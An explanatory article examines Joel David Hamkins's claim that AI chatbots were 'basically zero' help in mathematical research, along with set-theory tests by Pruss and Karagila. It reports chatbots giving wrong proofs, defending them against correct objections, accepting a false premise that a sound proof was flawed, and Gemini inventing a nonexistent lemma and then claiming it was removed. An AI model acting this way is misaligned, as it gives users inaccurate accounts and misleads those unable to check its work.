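# Joel David Hamkins's claim that AI models are no help in mathematical research

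## Who Hamkins is, and what mathematical research asks of an AI model

Joel David Hamkins is an American mathematician and philosopher who holds a chair of logic at the University of Notre Dame. In an interview published on 31 December 2025, he said that AI models had given him "basically zero" help with mathematics, and the press reported the remark in January 2026. He was referring to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They are first trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and solve problems. Whether they help a mathematician depends on what the mathematician needs, and Hamkins's needs are fairly specific.

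### A logician who works in company

According to his University of Notre Dame faculty page, *Joel David Hamkins*, he received his doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley in 1994, then held long-standing posts at the City University of New York and a professorship of logic at Oxford. His main field is set theory, the branch of logic that studies infinite collections and the axioms (statements accepted without proof as starting points) on which most mathematics rests. He is also the top-rated user of MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians ask and answer questions that come up in their work.

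Hamkins describes how he works in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Infinity, Paradoxes, Gödel Incompleteness & the Mathematical Multiverse*. He has been on MathOverflow since 2009 and has over 246,000 reputation points. He says he has close to a hundred co-authors and that mathematics is often "a kind of social activity" for him. Someone posts a question, he answers part of it, a third person has an idea that completes the solution, and the three of them write a paper. He says he could never have worked alone for years, as Andrew Wiles did on Fermat's Last Theorem.

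His work on infinite chess shows what he gets out of this. The game uses the ordinary pieces on a board without edges, and Hamkins wanted positions in which White can force checkmate but Black decides how long it takes, whether a thousand moves or a million. He worked with C. D. A. Evans, a philosopher and United States national master at chess. Hamkins drew up nearly all the positions, and Evans kept finding flaws in them. A pawn could be captured, or a bishop could escape from where it was supposed to be trapped, and the argument failed. Hamkins repeatedly revised the positions and brought them back to Evans until the arguments held.

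Fridman asked Hamkins whether he saw AI as a potential collaborator, so it is natural to read his answer by that standard. Evans was useful because his objections were right, and the exchange made progress because Hamkins changed the position when he saw the flaw. A chatbot doing Hamkins's part would have to produce arguments worth correcting and then accept the correction, while one doing Evans's part would have to find real flaws. A program used only to look up papers or tidy a manuscript has a much lower standard to meet.

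### What research involves beyond solving exercises

An open problem is a precise mathematical question to which nobody has published an answer. A school exercise has an answer, usually found by a method from the preceding chapter, but there is no guarantee that an open problem has an answer or that a known method will solve it. One of Hamkins's papers shows how such a problem arises and what working on it involves.

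The infinite sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … approaches a fixed total only because its positive and negative terms partly cancel. In the nineteenth century, Bernhard Riemann proved that reordering the terms of a sum like this can make the total any number, or leave the sum without a total. In 2015, Michael Hardy asked on MathOverflow how many reorderings are needed so that, for every such sum, at least one of them changes the total or leaves the sum without one. Although Riemann's theorem was well over a century old, Rodrigues (2026), in *Determining the Rearrangement Number*, knows of no earlier place where anyone explicitly asked this question.

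Choosing a question is part of mathematical research. *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten research-level questions for testing AI systems, counts it as one component, along with developing theories, finding answers and proving them. It tests only the answers, because they are the easiest part to measure. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *First Proof Second Batch* that finding good conjectures (statements mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved) and the right definitions is at least as important as proving things.

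Next, someone has to find out what is already known. Hardy's question drew partial answers on MathOverflow, and six people, including Hamkins, developed the work further. Much of *The Rearrangement Number* (Blass, Brendle and colleagues, 2016) compares the new quantity with others that set theorists had studied for years. This stage requires wide reading, and a program that could do only that might still save a mathematician weeks.

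Blass and colleagues show that no list of reorderings, with a first, a second, a third and so on without end, is enough to change the total of every sum of Hardy's kind. They start with any such sum and insert runs of zeros between its terms, long enough that each reordering on the list leaves all but finitely many of the nonzero terms in their original order. The zeros contribute nothing, so the total stays the same under every reordering on the list. Once someone has thought of the zeros, which is the hard part to teach, the rest is careful bookkeeping.

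The number of reorderings that the problem requires is therefore a larger infinity than that of the counting numbers. Blass and colleagues proved that the standard axioms of mathematics, called ZFC, allow neither a proof nor a disproof that this number is as large as the infinity of all points on a line. ZFC is named after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the Axiom of Choice, which permits picking one member from each of any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for choosing. ZF is the same list of axioms without the Axiom of Choice. Hamkins, in Mindscape's *Joel David Hamkins on Puzzles of Reality and Infinity*, says that basically all the fundamental open questions of set theory have turned out to be unsettled by the axioms in the same way. Fluent proofs of opposite answers can therefore both be wrong, and no computer can find out by running through the cases.

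Finally, other people check the work. The six authors left open whether their number always equals one of the older quantities. Rodrigues, who settled the question in 2026 with an AI model's help, thanks a colleague for pointing out a serious error in an earlier version.

### How one false step ruins a proof

A proof is an argument in which every step follows from axioms, definitions or results that someone has already proved. "Every" is the important word, as an example with prime numbers shows. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide.)

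One plausible but false claim is that if you multiply together the first few primes and add 1, the result, N, is always prime. The first five results are prime: 2 + 1 = 3, 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31, then 211 and 2,311. A proof seems easy too.

1. N is one more than a multiple of every prime on the list, so dividing N by any of them leaves a remainder of 1.
2. Therefore no prime smaller than N divides N.
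3. A whole number above 1 that no smaller prime divides is itself prime, so N is prime.

Steps 1 and 3 are correct, but step 2 is wrong because step 1 covered only the primes on the list, and there may be others below N. With the first six primes, N is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. This is a counterexample, a single object that shows a general statement to be false.

The proof can't be fixed, because the claim itself is false. But step 1 is worth keeping. It shows that any prime dividing N must be missing from the list, so no finite list can contain all the primes. This is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The flawed argument differs from Euclid's by only a few words, so the error is easy to miss, and a reader who rejects the whole argument also loses the part that is correct. How much a flawed answer is worth depends on whether the reader can find the bad line and has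 the patience to look for it.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) treats refutation as a core activity of research, on a level with discovery and proof. In practice, mathematicians alternate between the three. They make a guess, try to prove it, find a counterexample such as 30,031, and guess again.

### Proofs in prose and proofs that a computer checks

A person who asks a chatbot for a proof normally gets textbook-style prose with nothing to certify that it is correct, so the reader has to check it line by line. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, made a complaint similar to Hamkins's some months before he did, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (August 2025). In her experience, chatbots' arguments tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the cutting edge. In her own field, every model she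 asked made the same mistake of applying a fact about ordinary categories (a kind of algebraic structure) to an infinite-dimensional version where experts know it fails.

Mathematicians can also check a proof with Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, explains that a small trusted core of the program does the checking. Mathematicians also maintain a shared library for Lean that covers much of an undergraduate mathematics degree and a good deal beyond it. Lean would reject the false proof about primes at step 2, because that step requires a reason why primes off the list cannot divide N, and no such reason exists.

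An LLM can write proofs in Lean's language instead of English. The model may still be as unreliable as before, but Lean rejects its invalid proofs, so the mathematician doesn't mistake them for good ones. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, describes how this checking also lets people break a problem into small chunks, solve them separately and reassemble them, confident that every piece is correct.

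A proof checked in Lean still needs a human reader. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to confirm that this statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Translating research mathematics into formal language was also slow, skilled work in 2025. Set theorists have an extra reason to stay with prose. Hamkins remarks in the interview that set theory, despite its success as a foundation for mathematics, suits computer proof less well than its rivals do. He himself distinguishes chat, which his complaint is about, from tying a model to Lean, which he calls a "totally different" way of operating.

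### Where AI mathematics stood at the end of 2025

The best-known result of the year came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual six-problem contest for some of the world's strongest school pupils. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the problems, earning a gold-medal score of 35 points out of 42. Liu notes that former medallists graded OpenAI's answers and that only Google DeepMind's score was officially certified. The contest's president said the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped.

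However, Riehl reports that five commercially available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, failed to produce a single completely correct solution in a parallel trial that month by the testing site MathArena. And an Olympiad problem, however hard, has a known answer that fits into an exam. Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who arrived at Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal and found himself "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

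Small research results did follow, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes several. Terence Tao and three colleagues spent months trying AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. The system uses an LLM to write programs and improve them by trial and selection. It slightly beat the best known solution on 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Liu points out that such systems work best when the goal is a computable number, because another program can then score each attempt. That suits a search for the best arrangement of points on a grid, but it is hard to see what the score would be for most of Hamkins's questions about infinite sets.

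Ernest Ryu's experiment is closer to what Hamkins was after. In October 2025 Ryu, then a specialist in optimisation at the University of California, Los Angeles, took up a question about a method that Yurii Nesterov had published in 1983 for finding the lowest point of a mathematical landscape. Nobody had managed to prove that the method always settles at the bottom instead of overshooting for ever. Ryu put the question to ChatGPT, which kept giving him incorrect proofs. But the lines before each error often held correct partial results, so he checked every answer, kept the sound parts and fed them back with a new prompt. About twelve hours of work over three days gave him a simplified case, and the full proof took a few more days. He judged it good enough for a top journal in his field. (He later took a job at OpenAI.)

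By the end of 2025, an expert could get a new theorem out of a chatbot that was wrong most of the time, provided the expert did all the checking. Johannes Schmitt of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich told Quanta Magazine that many researchers find everything a model says "kind of wrong" and stop talking to it. Others, including Schmitt, put up with the bad ideas for the occasional good one. He found the mistakes strange because virtually nobody with mathematical training would make so many basic errors and also come up with subtle, original and correct ideas.

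## What Hamkins said, and how it was reported

Hamkins's remarks on AI take up about nine and a half minutes of a nearly four-hour conversation, the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Infinity, Paradoxes that Broke Mathematics, Gödel Incompleteness & the Multiverse*. They come at the end of the part on infinite chess and have no entry in the episode's chapter list. Hamkins had just been explaining how Evans found the holes in his chess positions. Fridman then remarked that LLMs were getting better and better at mathematics and asked his question about collaboration, the second half of which was about the future role of such systems.

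Hamkins talked for more than six minutes with hardly an interruption. He described his own experience, guessed at why other mathematicians' experience was different, and gave a theory of how LLMs produce bad proofs. Whether the theory is right is a separate question from whether he described his experience accurately and whether that experience was typical.

### No help, wrong answers and arguments about the errors

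On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hamkins first distinguished the systems available at the time from those that might come in later years. He said he had played around with various available systems, including paid ones, and had found them no help at all, "basically zero".

The detail about paying matters because AI companies tend to keep their strongest models for subscribers, so a mathematician who had tried only a free chatbot might have been judging a weaker product. It doesn't show which model Hamkins used, though, because a subscription usually includes several, and some spend far longer on a question than others.

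It is harder to know how much Hamkins tried. "Played around" sounds like scattered trials, whereas Ryu worked on a single question for days. But people also describe serious work that way, and a casual phrase in a long interview is weak evidence.

"Zero" is also broader than the experience he then described, which involved only mathematical questions and arguments. He didn't mention asking a model to search the literature, look for a counterexample or read a draft. Perhaps he had tried all of these and found none of them useful, or perhaps he was thinking only of proofs, since Fridman had asked him about a collaborator.

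He said the typical answer was "garbage", by which he meant mathematically incorrect. The word "typical" allows for exceptions. An incorrect answer can also be useful, as Ryu found, and Hamkins didn't say whether the incorrect answers he got contained anything sound. If they did, and he didn't think it was worth looking for, then his complaint is partly about the time that would take and not only about the models.

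Hamkins was most frustrated that, when he pointed out exactly where an argument went wrong, the AI would reply that it was totally fine.

He gave no example, but a puzzle from earlier in the interview can supply one. Hilbert's Hotel is an imaginary hotel with a room for every whole number from 0 upwards, and every room is taken. A train arrives with infinitely many cars, each with infinitely many seats, and all the passengers want rooms. The manager moves every guest to the room whose number is double that of their current room, which leaves the odd-numbered rooms empty. The manager must then give each passenger a different odd-numbered room.

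Hamkins's solution puts the passenger from car C, seat S in room 3^C × 5^S. This number is always odd, and no two passengers share a room, because a whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. Room 75, for instance, is 3 × 5 × 5, so its guest must have come from car 1, seat 2.

Suppose a chatbot proposes room 2 × (C + S) + 1 instead. This rule is simpler, and the room number is still always odd. But it puts the passengers from car 1, seat 2 and car 2, seat 1 in the same room, room 7, so it doesn't work. If someone points this out and the chatbot answers "it's totally fine," it has failed in a second way, which is worse for a collaboration like the one Hamkins had with Evans.

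Chatbots are better known for the opposite fault, sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user appears to believe. A sycophantic model would have given in to Hamkins even where he was mistaken. The two faults cause much the same problem for a mathematician, because in both cases the model's reply to an objection doesn't indicate whether the objection is right.

Hamkins said that if a person had treated him like this, he would refuse to talk to that person again. He added that with AI, one has to overlook such flaws. A newspaper that quoted only the first remark could make him sound as if he had given up on AI.

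### The allowances he made

Hamkins then summed up his position more mildly than "garbage" would suggest. He said, using the word "current" twice, that he tends to be a sceptic about the current value of the current systems for mathematical reasoning, which seems to him unreliable.

Hamkins immediately added that he knew for a fact that several prominent mathematicians, for whom he has enormous respect, said AI helped them. He said this often greatly surprised him, because his own experience was the opposite.

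Hamkins offered his own use of AI as one possible explanation. He said that his process might be no good, that he might not be interacting with AI in the right way yet, and that he might just need to improve his skill. If so, "basically zero" reflects how well he used the models in 2025, and someone else could have got some help from the same models with the same questions.

In the same remarks, he said he also used AI for programming and for generating images, where he found it "amazingly powerful and helpful". So he had no general objection to the technology and could get good results from it elsewhere. He may still have been bad at using it for mathematics, since a person could easily be good at getting code out of a chatbot but not proofs. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, and anyone can look at a picture and decide whether it will do, but there is no such quick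 test for a proof in prose.

His other explanation was that the successes he had heard about might have involved a huge amount of interaction, with the mathematicians supplying the mathematical ideas. He only suspected this, and named no case. People can check by reading a full record of a conversation to see who proposed what, and Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, later ran a trial that bears directly on the question.

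If Hamkins was using the models badly, his colleagues' reports are the better guide to what AI can do, but if his colleagues were supplying the ideas themselves, his own report is. Ryu's case doesn't fit either explanation neatly. He interacted with ChatGPT a great deal and decided what to keep and what to ask next, but ChatGPT wrote the partial results he kept.

The models may also have been better at other people's mathematics than at Hamkins's, a possibility he didn't raise. That would fit Riehl's experience at the cutting edge of her own field. Optimisation, where Ryu works, has an enormous literature and many routine techniques. A set theorist who asked about infinite collections might have got worse answers from the same model, even if he used it skilfully and other people's successes involved no hidden human ideas.

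### A doubt that reaches beyond current systems

Hamkins was also sceptical because of how LLMs work. In his view, a model gives an argument that sounds like a proof but isn't one, and he compared the result to his own undergraduate homework, which was beautifully typeset and full of mistakes.

The conversation then turned from usefulness to danger. Hamkins worried that an ordinary person who asks a chatbot for a mathematical argument, and isn't especially alert to errors, might wrongly think the chatbot was very helpful. Hamkins could spot the errors himself, so he lost only time and patience.

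At this point he exempted systems tied to Lean, but he didn't say that he had used one or that it would have helped him, and he went straight back to talking about chat. He may have meant only that such systems are less likely to fool anyone.

Hamkins ended by wondering whether anyone could build a system that produces genuine mathematical insight without having what he would call mathematical understanding. He thought existing methods draw too much on how words appear on the page in mathematical arguments, and not enough on the concepts those arguments are about.

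This is slightly at odds with how he began, by setting future systems aside. His verdict of "basically zero" applies only to the systems he had tried, but a doubt about the whole method also applies to next year's models if developers build them in the same way. A better chatbot could make the verdict out of date, but the doubt would remain unless the chatbot produced something that Hamkins would recognise as insight. He was wondering aloud here and made no prediction. He never directly answered the second half of Fridman's question, about the future role of AI.

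A few minutes later Fridman asked him for the most beautiful idea in philosophy, and Hamkins chose the distinction between truth and proof. He said that truth is about what is really the case, while proof is about how we come to know it. Someone who thinks of proof this way will have little use for a chatbot's argument that reaches a true conclusion without showing how we know it.

### Fridman's reply

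Fridman, who is a programmer, didn't dispute that the answers were wrong. He replied that it takes real skill to give an LLM enough information for it to be a good collaborator. Because it isn't human, he said, the user has to give it everything they can, including their body of work and way of thinking. He said he had programmer friends who felt as Hamkins did, but that he had got better at this with practice, perhaps because he likes putting his thoughts into ordinary language.

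To follow this advice, Hamkins might give a model his papers on a subject, his failed attempts and his reasons for expecting a certain answer before asking his question. Evans needed less of this preparation, or none, because he already knew chess and could ask about the rest. It is unclear whether Hamkins had ever worked with a model this way. He had already said that he might be interacting with it wrongly, so Fridman was addressing a possibility Hamkins had raised himself.

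Fridman also had a different idea of how the models help. He valued the inspiration he got from a system that draws on more facts than he knows and can connect distant fields, though the user still has to get to the answer. He admitted that this takes extreme patience and that he often ends up thinking the model doesn't understand at all. He said a user who can look past that might find some brilliant little insights.

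This is a fair answer to "zero", since a wrong proof can contain a useful suggestion. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about arguing. If a model defends its mistakes, a patient mathematician can continue the conversation, but still has to do all the correcting and can't count on the corrections changing the model's answers. Fridman also limited his claim to programming, for which he noted there is a great deal of training data. He saw promising possibilities for AI as a good collaborator, which he contrasted with a system that provides genius-level insights.

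Hamkins replied that it was probably true. He then said he had to assume that the training data for mathematics included answers from MathOverflow. Fridman told him that in that case he was essentially talking to himself. "Yeah, maybe," said Hamkins, and Fridman changed the subject.

They treated this as a joke, but it suggests another reason why the top-rated user of MathOverflow might get so little from a chatbot. Suppose a model can accurately repeat one of his explanations. That might save days of work for a graduate student who had never seen it, but Hamkins would learn nothing, because he wrote it. A model that mostly passes on what experts have already written is least useful to those experts, who are also best able to see where it goes wrong. So even if his "zero" is accurate, a student could learn very little from it about what to expect. Neither man drew this conclusion, and it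 wouldn't explain why the answers were incorrect.

### "Useless": the newspapers' version

The Economic Times, the Times of India and other newspapers picked up the story in January 2026, and other sites reposted it. They wrote that Hamkins had declared AI models "useless" for mathematics, but he doesn't use that word in the passage.

Hamkins said that AI was not helpful "to me". He knew of mathematicians who did find it helpful, respected them, and suspected that the trouble might be his own technique. Reporting this as "useless" turns his statement about himself into a general claim about the models, which he had just given reasons to doubt.

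The coverage also dropped most of his caveats, which made his remarks read as a leading expert's considered finding that LLMs can't do mathematics. In his full remarks, he was puzzled that LLMs worked so badly for him when colleagues he admires speak well of them, and he offered some guesses as to why.

The harsh tone of the reports came from Hamkins himself. He used the words "basically zero" and "garbage", and he made the remark about refusing to talk to a person who behaved like that. A report that made him sound mildly disappointed would also have been wrong.

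The January dates also make his remarks look slightly newer than they are. The Lex Fridman Podcast had released the episode on New Year's Eve, and Hamkins must have tried the models before then, though he didn't say when. A few months could make a real difference. Ryu began his experiment only three months after the commercial models had done so badly in MathArena's Olympiad trial. If most of Hamkins's trials took place in the spring of 2025, his "current systems" were already out of date when the episode came out.

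### What nobody can check

Hamkins didn't name any models, describe any of the problems he had set them, provide prompts or transcripts, or say how many times he had tried. That is understandable for a podcast guest answering a question that came up after three and a half hours of talk about infinity. But without those details, nobody can rerun his trials on the same model, or on a newer one, to see whether the answers are still garbage.

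The most important missing detail is which problems the models were given. "Garbage" would be a damning result on an exercise from a graduate textbook, but much less surprising on a question that set theorists had failed to answer for twenty years. Riehl's complaint is more useful here because she named the mistake that the models made, so anyone who knows the subject can put her question to a new model and look for the same error.

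Transcripts would also settle what happened in the arguments. Hamkins is very probably right that the answers were wrong, since few people are better placed to recognise a bad proof in set theory. Still, experts sometimes misread a correct argument that takes an unfamiliar route, and an outsider can't tell whether the expert or the chatbot is mistaken just from knowing that they disagree. A transcript would also show whether he explained the error in full or only said that a step failed, which might affect how the model replied.

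His testimony is therefore strongest as evidence that the models he tried often gave him wrong mathematics. It is weaker evidence of how often this happened, and weaker still of the cause.

### Since the interview

Hamkins has continued to lecture and write, mostly about infinity. Hamkins (2026), *A Conversation on Philosophy, Mathematics, and the Mysteries of Infinity*, introduces an interview he gave on 22 July 2026 at Peking University, where he is a guest professor until 2028. His summary, dated 9 November, mentions the nature of mathematical truth, advice for young researchers and potentialism, the view that an infinite process can always continue but never forms a finished whole. On 9 September he had posted a lecture on the same dispute about infinity, Hamkins (2026), *Potential versus Actual Infinity*. Neither the summary nor his introduction to the lecture mentions AI, but both posts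 are about infinity, so the omission doesn't show whether he has changed his mind.

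## Two set-theory tests from the same winter

Hamkins left no record of his trials that anyone can check, but two other academics tested chatbots on set theory within three weeks of his interview and described the results. Alexander Pruss, a philosopher at Baylor University, wanted answers he didn't have, and posted *Using general purpose LLMs to help with set theory questions* on 11 December 2025. Asaf Karagila, a set theorist at the University of Leeds, posted *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened* on 12 January 2026, after asking a misleading question he already knew the answer to, to see what ChatGPT would do. Neither post is a full transcript, but both include enough of the questions and replies for a reader to check the main points.

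### Pruss's questions about the size of a space

Pruss begins with a failure from the week before, when he asked Gemini whether one can prove a strengthened version of Cantor's theorem (that every set has more subsets than members) without the Axiom of Choice. Gemini assumed the opposite and tried to derive a contradiction. It proved several things correctly but then claimed a contradiction that wasn't there. One step needed more explanation, and the explanation Gemini gave sounded right but relied on Choice, which Pruss had ruled out in his question. When he objected, Gemini conceded this but replied that it had used only a weaker form of Choice that mathematicians widely accept. This was true but didn't answer his objection. ChatGPT made a different mistake, and Pruss finally got a correct answer by asking on MathOverflow.

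The questions of 11 December came up while Pruss was thinking about Martin's Axiom, which set theorists sometimes add to ZFC and which he hardly knew. It concerns topological spaces, which are sets of points with a choice of which regions count as open. Pruss was interested in compact Hausdorff spaces (two standard conditions that rule out badly behaved spaces) that also satisfy the countable chain condition, which forbids any uncountable collection of non-empty open regions that don't overlap. The number line satisfies it because every open interval contains a fraction, and since one can list all the fractions, one can also list any collection of non-overlapping intervals.

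His two questions were these:

1. Is there an upper limit on how many points such a space can have?
2. Is every such space separable? That is, does it have a countable set of points that reaches into every non-empty open region, as the fractions do on the number line?

The answer to both questions is no. A yes to question 2 would imply a yes to question 1, because there is a limit on how many points a Hausdorff space with a countable set of that kind can have.

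Gemini answered yes to question 1. It called the question a "classic" and cited a deep 1974 result by Shapirovskii as implying a yes to question 2. Its account of the result included a garbled formula whose "if" part was only that a quantity equals itself. Pruss admits he didn't take this warning sign seriously enough. He had trouble finding Shapirovskii's paper, so he put question 2 to ChatGPT.

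ChatGPT replied that the statement was "not provable in ZFC," which is correct, since ZFC refutes it. But ChatGPT also wrongly said that the axioms leave open whether a counterexample exists. Pruss discovered the error through a web search. The top-ranked answer on a question-and-answer page gave an example that, combined with a basic theorem about compact spaces, disproves the statement, and he could see for himself that it worked. A lower-ranked answer on the same page gave a different counterexample, whose existence depends on extra axioms. He suspects that ChatGPT read too much into that answer.

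Roy (1989), in *Is the product of ccc spaces a ccc space?*, gives an example that answers both questions. It uses a collection of on/off switches, with more switches than there are points on a line. A point of the space is a setting of all the switches, and a basic open region consists of all the settings that share specified positions for some finite group of switches.

This space satisfies the countable chain condition. If a fair coin toss sets each switch, a region that fixes n switches has probability 1/2ⁿ. The probabilities of regions that don't overlap add up to at most 1, so at most 2ⁿ of them can fix exactly n switches. Adding these up for every n gives only countably many non-overlapping regions.

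But the space isn't separable. Suppose a countable list of settings included at least one from every region. For any two switches, some setting on the list would have the first on and the second off, so no two switches could be on in exactly the same settings from the list. There would then be at most as many switches as there are ways to choose part of the list, which is the number of points on a line, but there are more switches than that. On question 1, the collection of switches can be as big as one likes, and there are always more settings than switches, so the number of points has no limit.

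After finding a counterexample to question 2, Pruss saw with a little thought that the answer to question 1 was also no. He then tried the chatbots again. In a new session, Gemini gave essentially the same wrong answer to question 2 as ChatGPT had, contradicting what it had told him earlier. ChatGPT answered question 1 correctly, but its argument stated an inequality and then relied on the reverse. Pruss remarks that it had a 50% chance of being right anyway. Three of the four answers were wrong, and the fourth had a bad argument. In a comment under the post, he added that he had used the default settings and that Gemini 3 Pro got question 1 right.

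Pruss still thought Gemini had helped him. Its first answer was wrong, but it connected the two questions, which he felt he should have done himself, and following that connection led him to the right answer to both. Ryu had used ChatGPT's failed proofs in a similar way, on a larger scale. Pruss advises that people who know what they are doing can get something useful from these tools, but can't trust any chatbot claim about set theory, even one that cites a source.

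### Karagila's loaded question

Karagila had noticed several preprints with obvious mistakes whose authors had evidently asked a chatbot to analyse an idea and write it up. He thought part of the problem was chatbots' tendency to please the user. So he gave the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 a link to one of his own papers, *The first measurable can be the first inaccessible cardinal* (Gitik, Hayut and Karagila, 2024), and asked it where the mistake was in the "incorrect proof" of one of the theorems. The proof was correct, and a journal had accepted the paper.

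The theorem concerns a very large infinite number, written κ (kappa). An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite number too large to reach from below by the usual ways of building bigger sets. A measurable cardinal satisfies a stronger condition, which the disputed step below depends on. Under the Axiom of Choice, every measurable cardinal has inaccessible cardinals below it, so the smallest measurable cardinal can't be the smallest inaccessible one. Without Choice, the two can be the same.

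Gitik and colleagues construct a universe of sets in which this coincidence happens, starting from a much stronger kind of cardinal, called κ⁺⁺-supercompact. They also prove that wherever it happens, there is a smaller universe inside the original one in which κ has a Mitchell order of at least κ + 1. The Mitchell order indicates how strongly measurable a cardinal is. Karagila asked only about the second result.

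ChatGPT first replied, in effect, that the theorem would need a κ⁺⁺-supercompact cardinal and that the best known result was an order of at least 2. Neither point shows a mistake in the proof. The supercompact cardinal is the starting assumption of the paper's other theorem. The bound of 2 comes from an earlier paper, Hayut and Karagila (2026), *Small Measurable Cardinals*, and improving it was the point of the new paper.

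When Karagila asked for clarification, ChatGPT went through the proof and added a step that the authors never take, in which κ is both the smallest measurable and the smallest inaccessible cardinal in the core model K, the smaller universe that the theorem is about. That is impossible because K satisfies the Axiom of Choice.

When he pointed out that the proof works differently, by repeatedly using the Mitchell covering lemma, ChatGPT agreed and called this "exactly the right pressure point". But it still said that the proof applied the lemma incorrectly, and that this mistake was subtler.

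From then on ChatGPT stuck to one complaint, that the authors hadn't exhibited the "coherent sequence" of measures they needed. To support this, it told Karagila that a normal measure on κ could concentrate on cardinals of order at least α without κ having an order greater than α. He objected several times, saying he was confused and citing a relevant definition or theorem, but ChatGPT repeated its position and told him that normality didn't matter. When he used up his allowance, ChatGPT had neither backed down nor given a correct argument.

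### The disputed step

ChatGPT was wrong about this, and explaining why takes only a few definitions. A measure on κ divides the sets of ordinals below κ into large and small ones. (Ordinals are the numbers that continue counting past the finite ones.) Exactly one of any set and its complement is large. A set with a single member is small. The intersection of fewer than κ large sets, meaning the part they all share, is also large. An uncountable cardinal is measurable if it has such a measure, and a measure concentrates on a set if that set is large under the measure.

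A measure is normal if, whenever a function sends every ordinal in some large set to a smaller ordinal, the function has the same value throughout some large set.

Every measure D also produces an alternative universe, its ultrapower M. Each object in M comes from a function defined on the ordinals below κ, and two functions give the same object if they agree on a large set. A statement is true of the object in M exactly when it is true of the function's values on a large set. The constant function with value 5 gives the number 5, and the same holds for every other ordinal below κ.

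*The Ultrapower Axiom* (2020) includes a lemma that a measure of this kind is normal exactly when the identity function, which leaves every ordinal as it is, gives κ itself. The forward direction is easy to see. Any ordinal in M smaller than the one the identity function gives comes from a function whose values are smaller than their inputs. If D is normal, such a function is constant on a large set, so it gives an ordinal below κ. The identity function therefore gives the first ordinal after all those below κ, which is κ.

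The Mitchell order ranks the normal measures on κ, placing one below another if it belongs to the other's ultrapower. A measure's order is the smallest ordinal greater than the orders of all the measures below it, so a measure with none below it has order 0. The order of κ is the smallest ordinal greater than the orders of all its normal measures, so it is at least 1 if κ is measurable and 0 otherwise.

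Now suppose that α is an ordinal below κ and that D is a normal measure concentrating on cardinals of order at least α.

1. The identity function takes values of order at least α on a large set. So in M, the object it gives has order at least α.
2. Because D is normal, that object is κ. So κ has order at least α in M.
3. The normal measures on κ that belong to M are, by definition, the ones below D. Carmody (2026), in *Mitchell rank for supercompactness*, proves that M also ranks them correctly, so the order of κ in M is equal to the order of D. Therefore D has order at least α.
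4. The order of κ is greater than the order of each of its normal measures, including D. So it is greater than α.

If α is 1, for instance, D concentrates on measurable cardinals. Then κ is measurable in M, so M contains a normal measure on κ. That measure is below D, so D has order at least 1 and κ has order at least 2.

Step 2 uses normality, and without it the conclusion can fail. Let κ be the smallest measurable cardinal that has other measurable cardinals arbitrarily close below it, assuming there is one. Its order is exactly 1. If it were higher, some normal measure on κ would concentrate on measurable cardinals, and many of those would also have measurable cardinals arbitrarily close below them, so κ would not be the smallest. Any normal measure on κ can be used to define a new measure, which counts a set X as large if the normal measure counts as large the set of ordinals whose next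 measurable cardinal is in X. The new measure concentrates on measurable cardinals, which have order at least 1, but the order of κ is still only 1. For this measure, the identity function gives a cardinal above κ, so step 1 gives no information about κ.

ChatGPT's objection would therefore have been correct for measures in general, but Karagila was talking about normal measures, and ChatGPT had told him to disregard normality.

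Gitik and colleagues had been careful about this. Without the Axiom of Choice, a measurable cardinal may have no normal measure, so they start with an arbitrary measure and derive from it a measure that is normal for a smaller universe. They then show that the derived measure concentrates on cardinals of order at least α for every α below κ. Since a single measure does this for every such α, its own order is at least κ, and the order of κ is at least κ + 1. They don't need to write out a sequence of measures, because step 3 guarantees the lower measures used in the argument.

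### A neutral question, and two modes of Gemini

On another day, Karagila asked ChatGPT to analyse the proof without suggesting that anything was wrong with it. He used a temporary chat so the model couldn't draw on the earlier conversation. It did what he calls an "okayish job" and told him that the proof seemed correct.

He also tried Gemini 3 in its "thinking" mode. Its first answer was confused about who had written the paper but correct about the content. It then mentioned a claim on MathOverflow that a single measurable cardinal was enough to get the result. When Karagila asked for a reference, Gemini corrected itself. The claim was about making the smallest measurable cardinal the smallest Mahlo cardinal, a stronger kind of inaccessible cardinal, and Hayut and Karagila had proved that from a single measurable. Gemini assessed the new proof as probably correct and noted that mathematicians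 seemed to have accepted it.

Gemini's "Pro" mode did worse. It reported a mistake in Lemma 3.2, but the paper has no Lemma 3.2. There is a Theorem 3.2, but it is unrelated to the result Karagila had asked about, which is in the next part of the paper. When he pointed out that the lemma didn't exist, Gemini responded that the authors had removed it in a revision. When he challenged that too, it responded that the problem was in the paper's other main theorem and that the result he had asked about seemed to be correct.

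### Agreeing with the premise, resisting the corrections

Karagila's first question tested whether ChatGPT would reject a false premise. A good human referee given the same request could have replied that there was no mistake to find. ChatGPT showed ordinary sycophancy by accepting that there was one, but then it resisted the user's corrections, which looks like the opposite.

The two can be compatible, though. Once a model has accepted that a proof is wrong, it has to find a new flaw each time the user refutes one. Karagila also objected quite gently. He said he was confused, and he doesn't mention telling ChatGPT that the proof was right or that he was one of its authors. ChatGPT may have been siding with his first message against his later ones, or it may have misunderstood the Mitchell order. A single conversation isn't enough to tell which.

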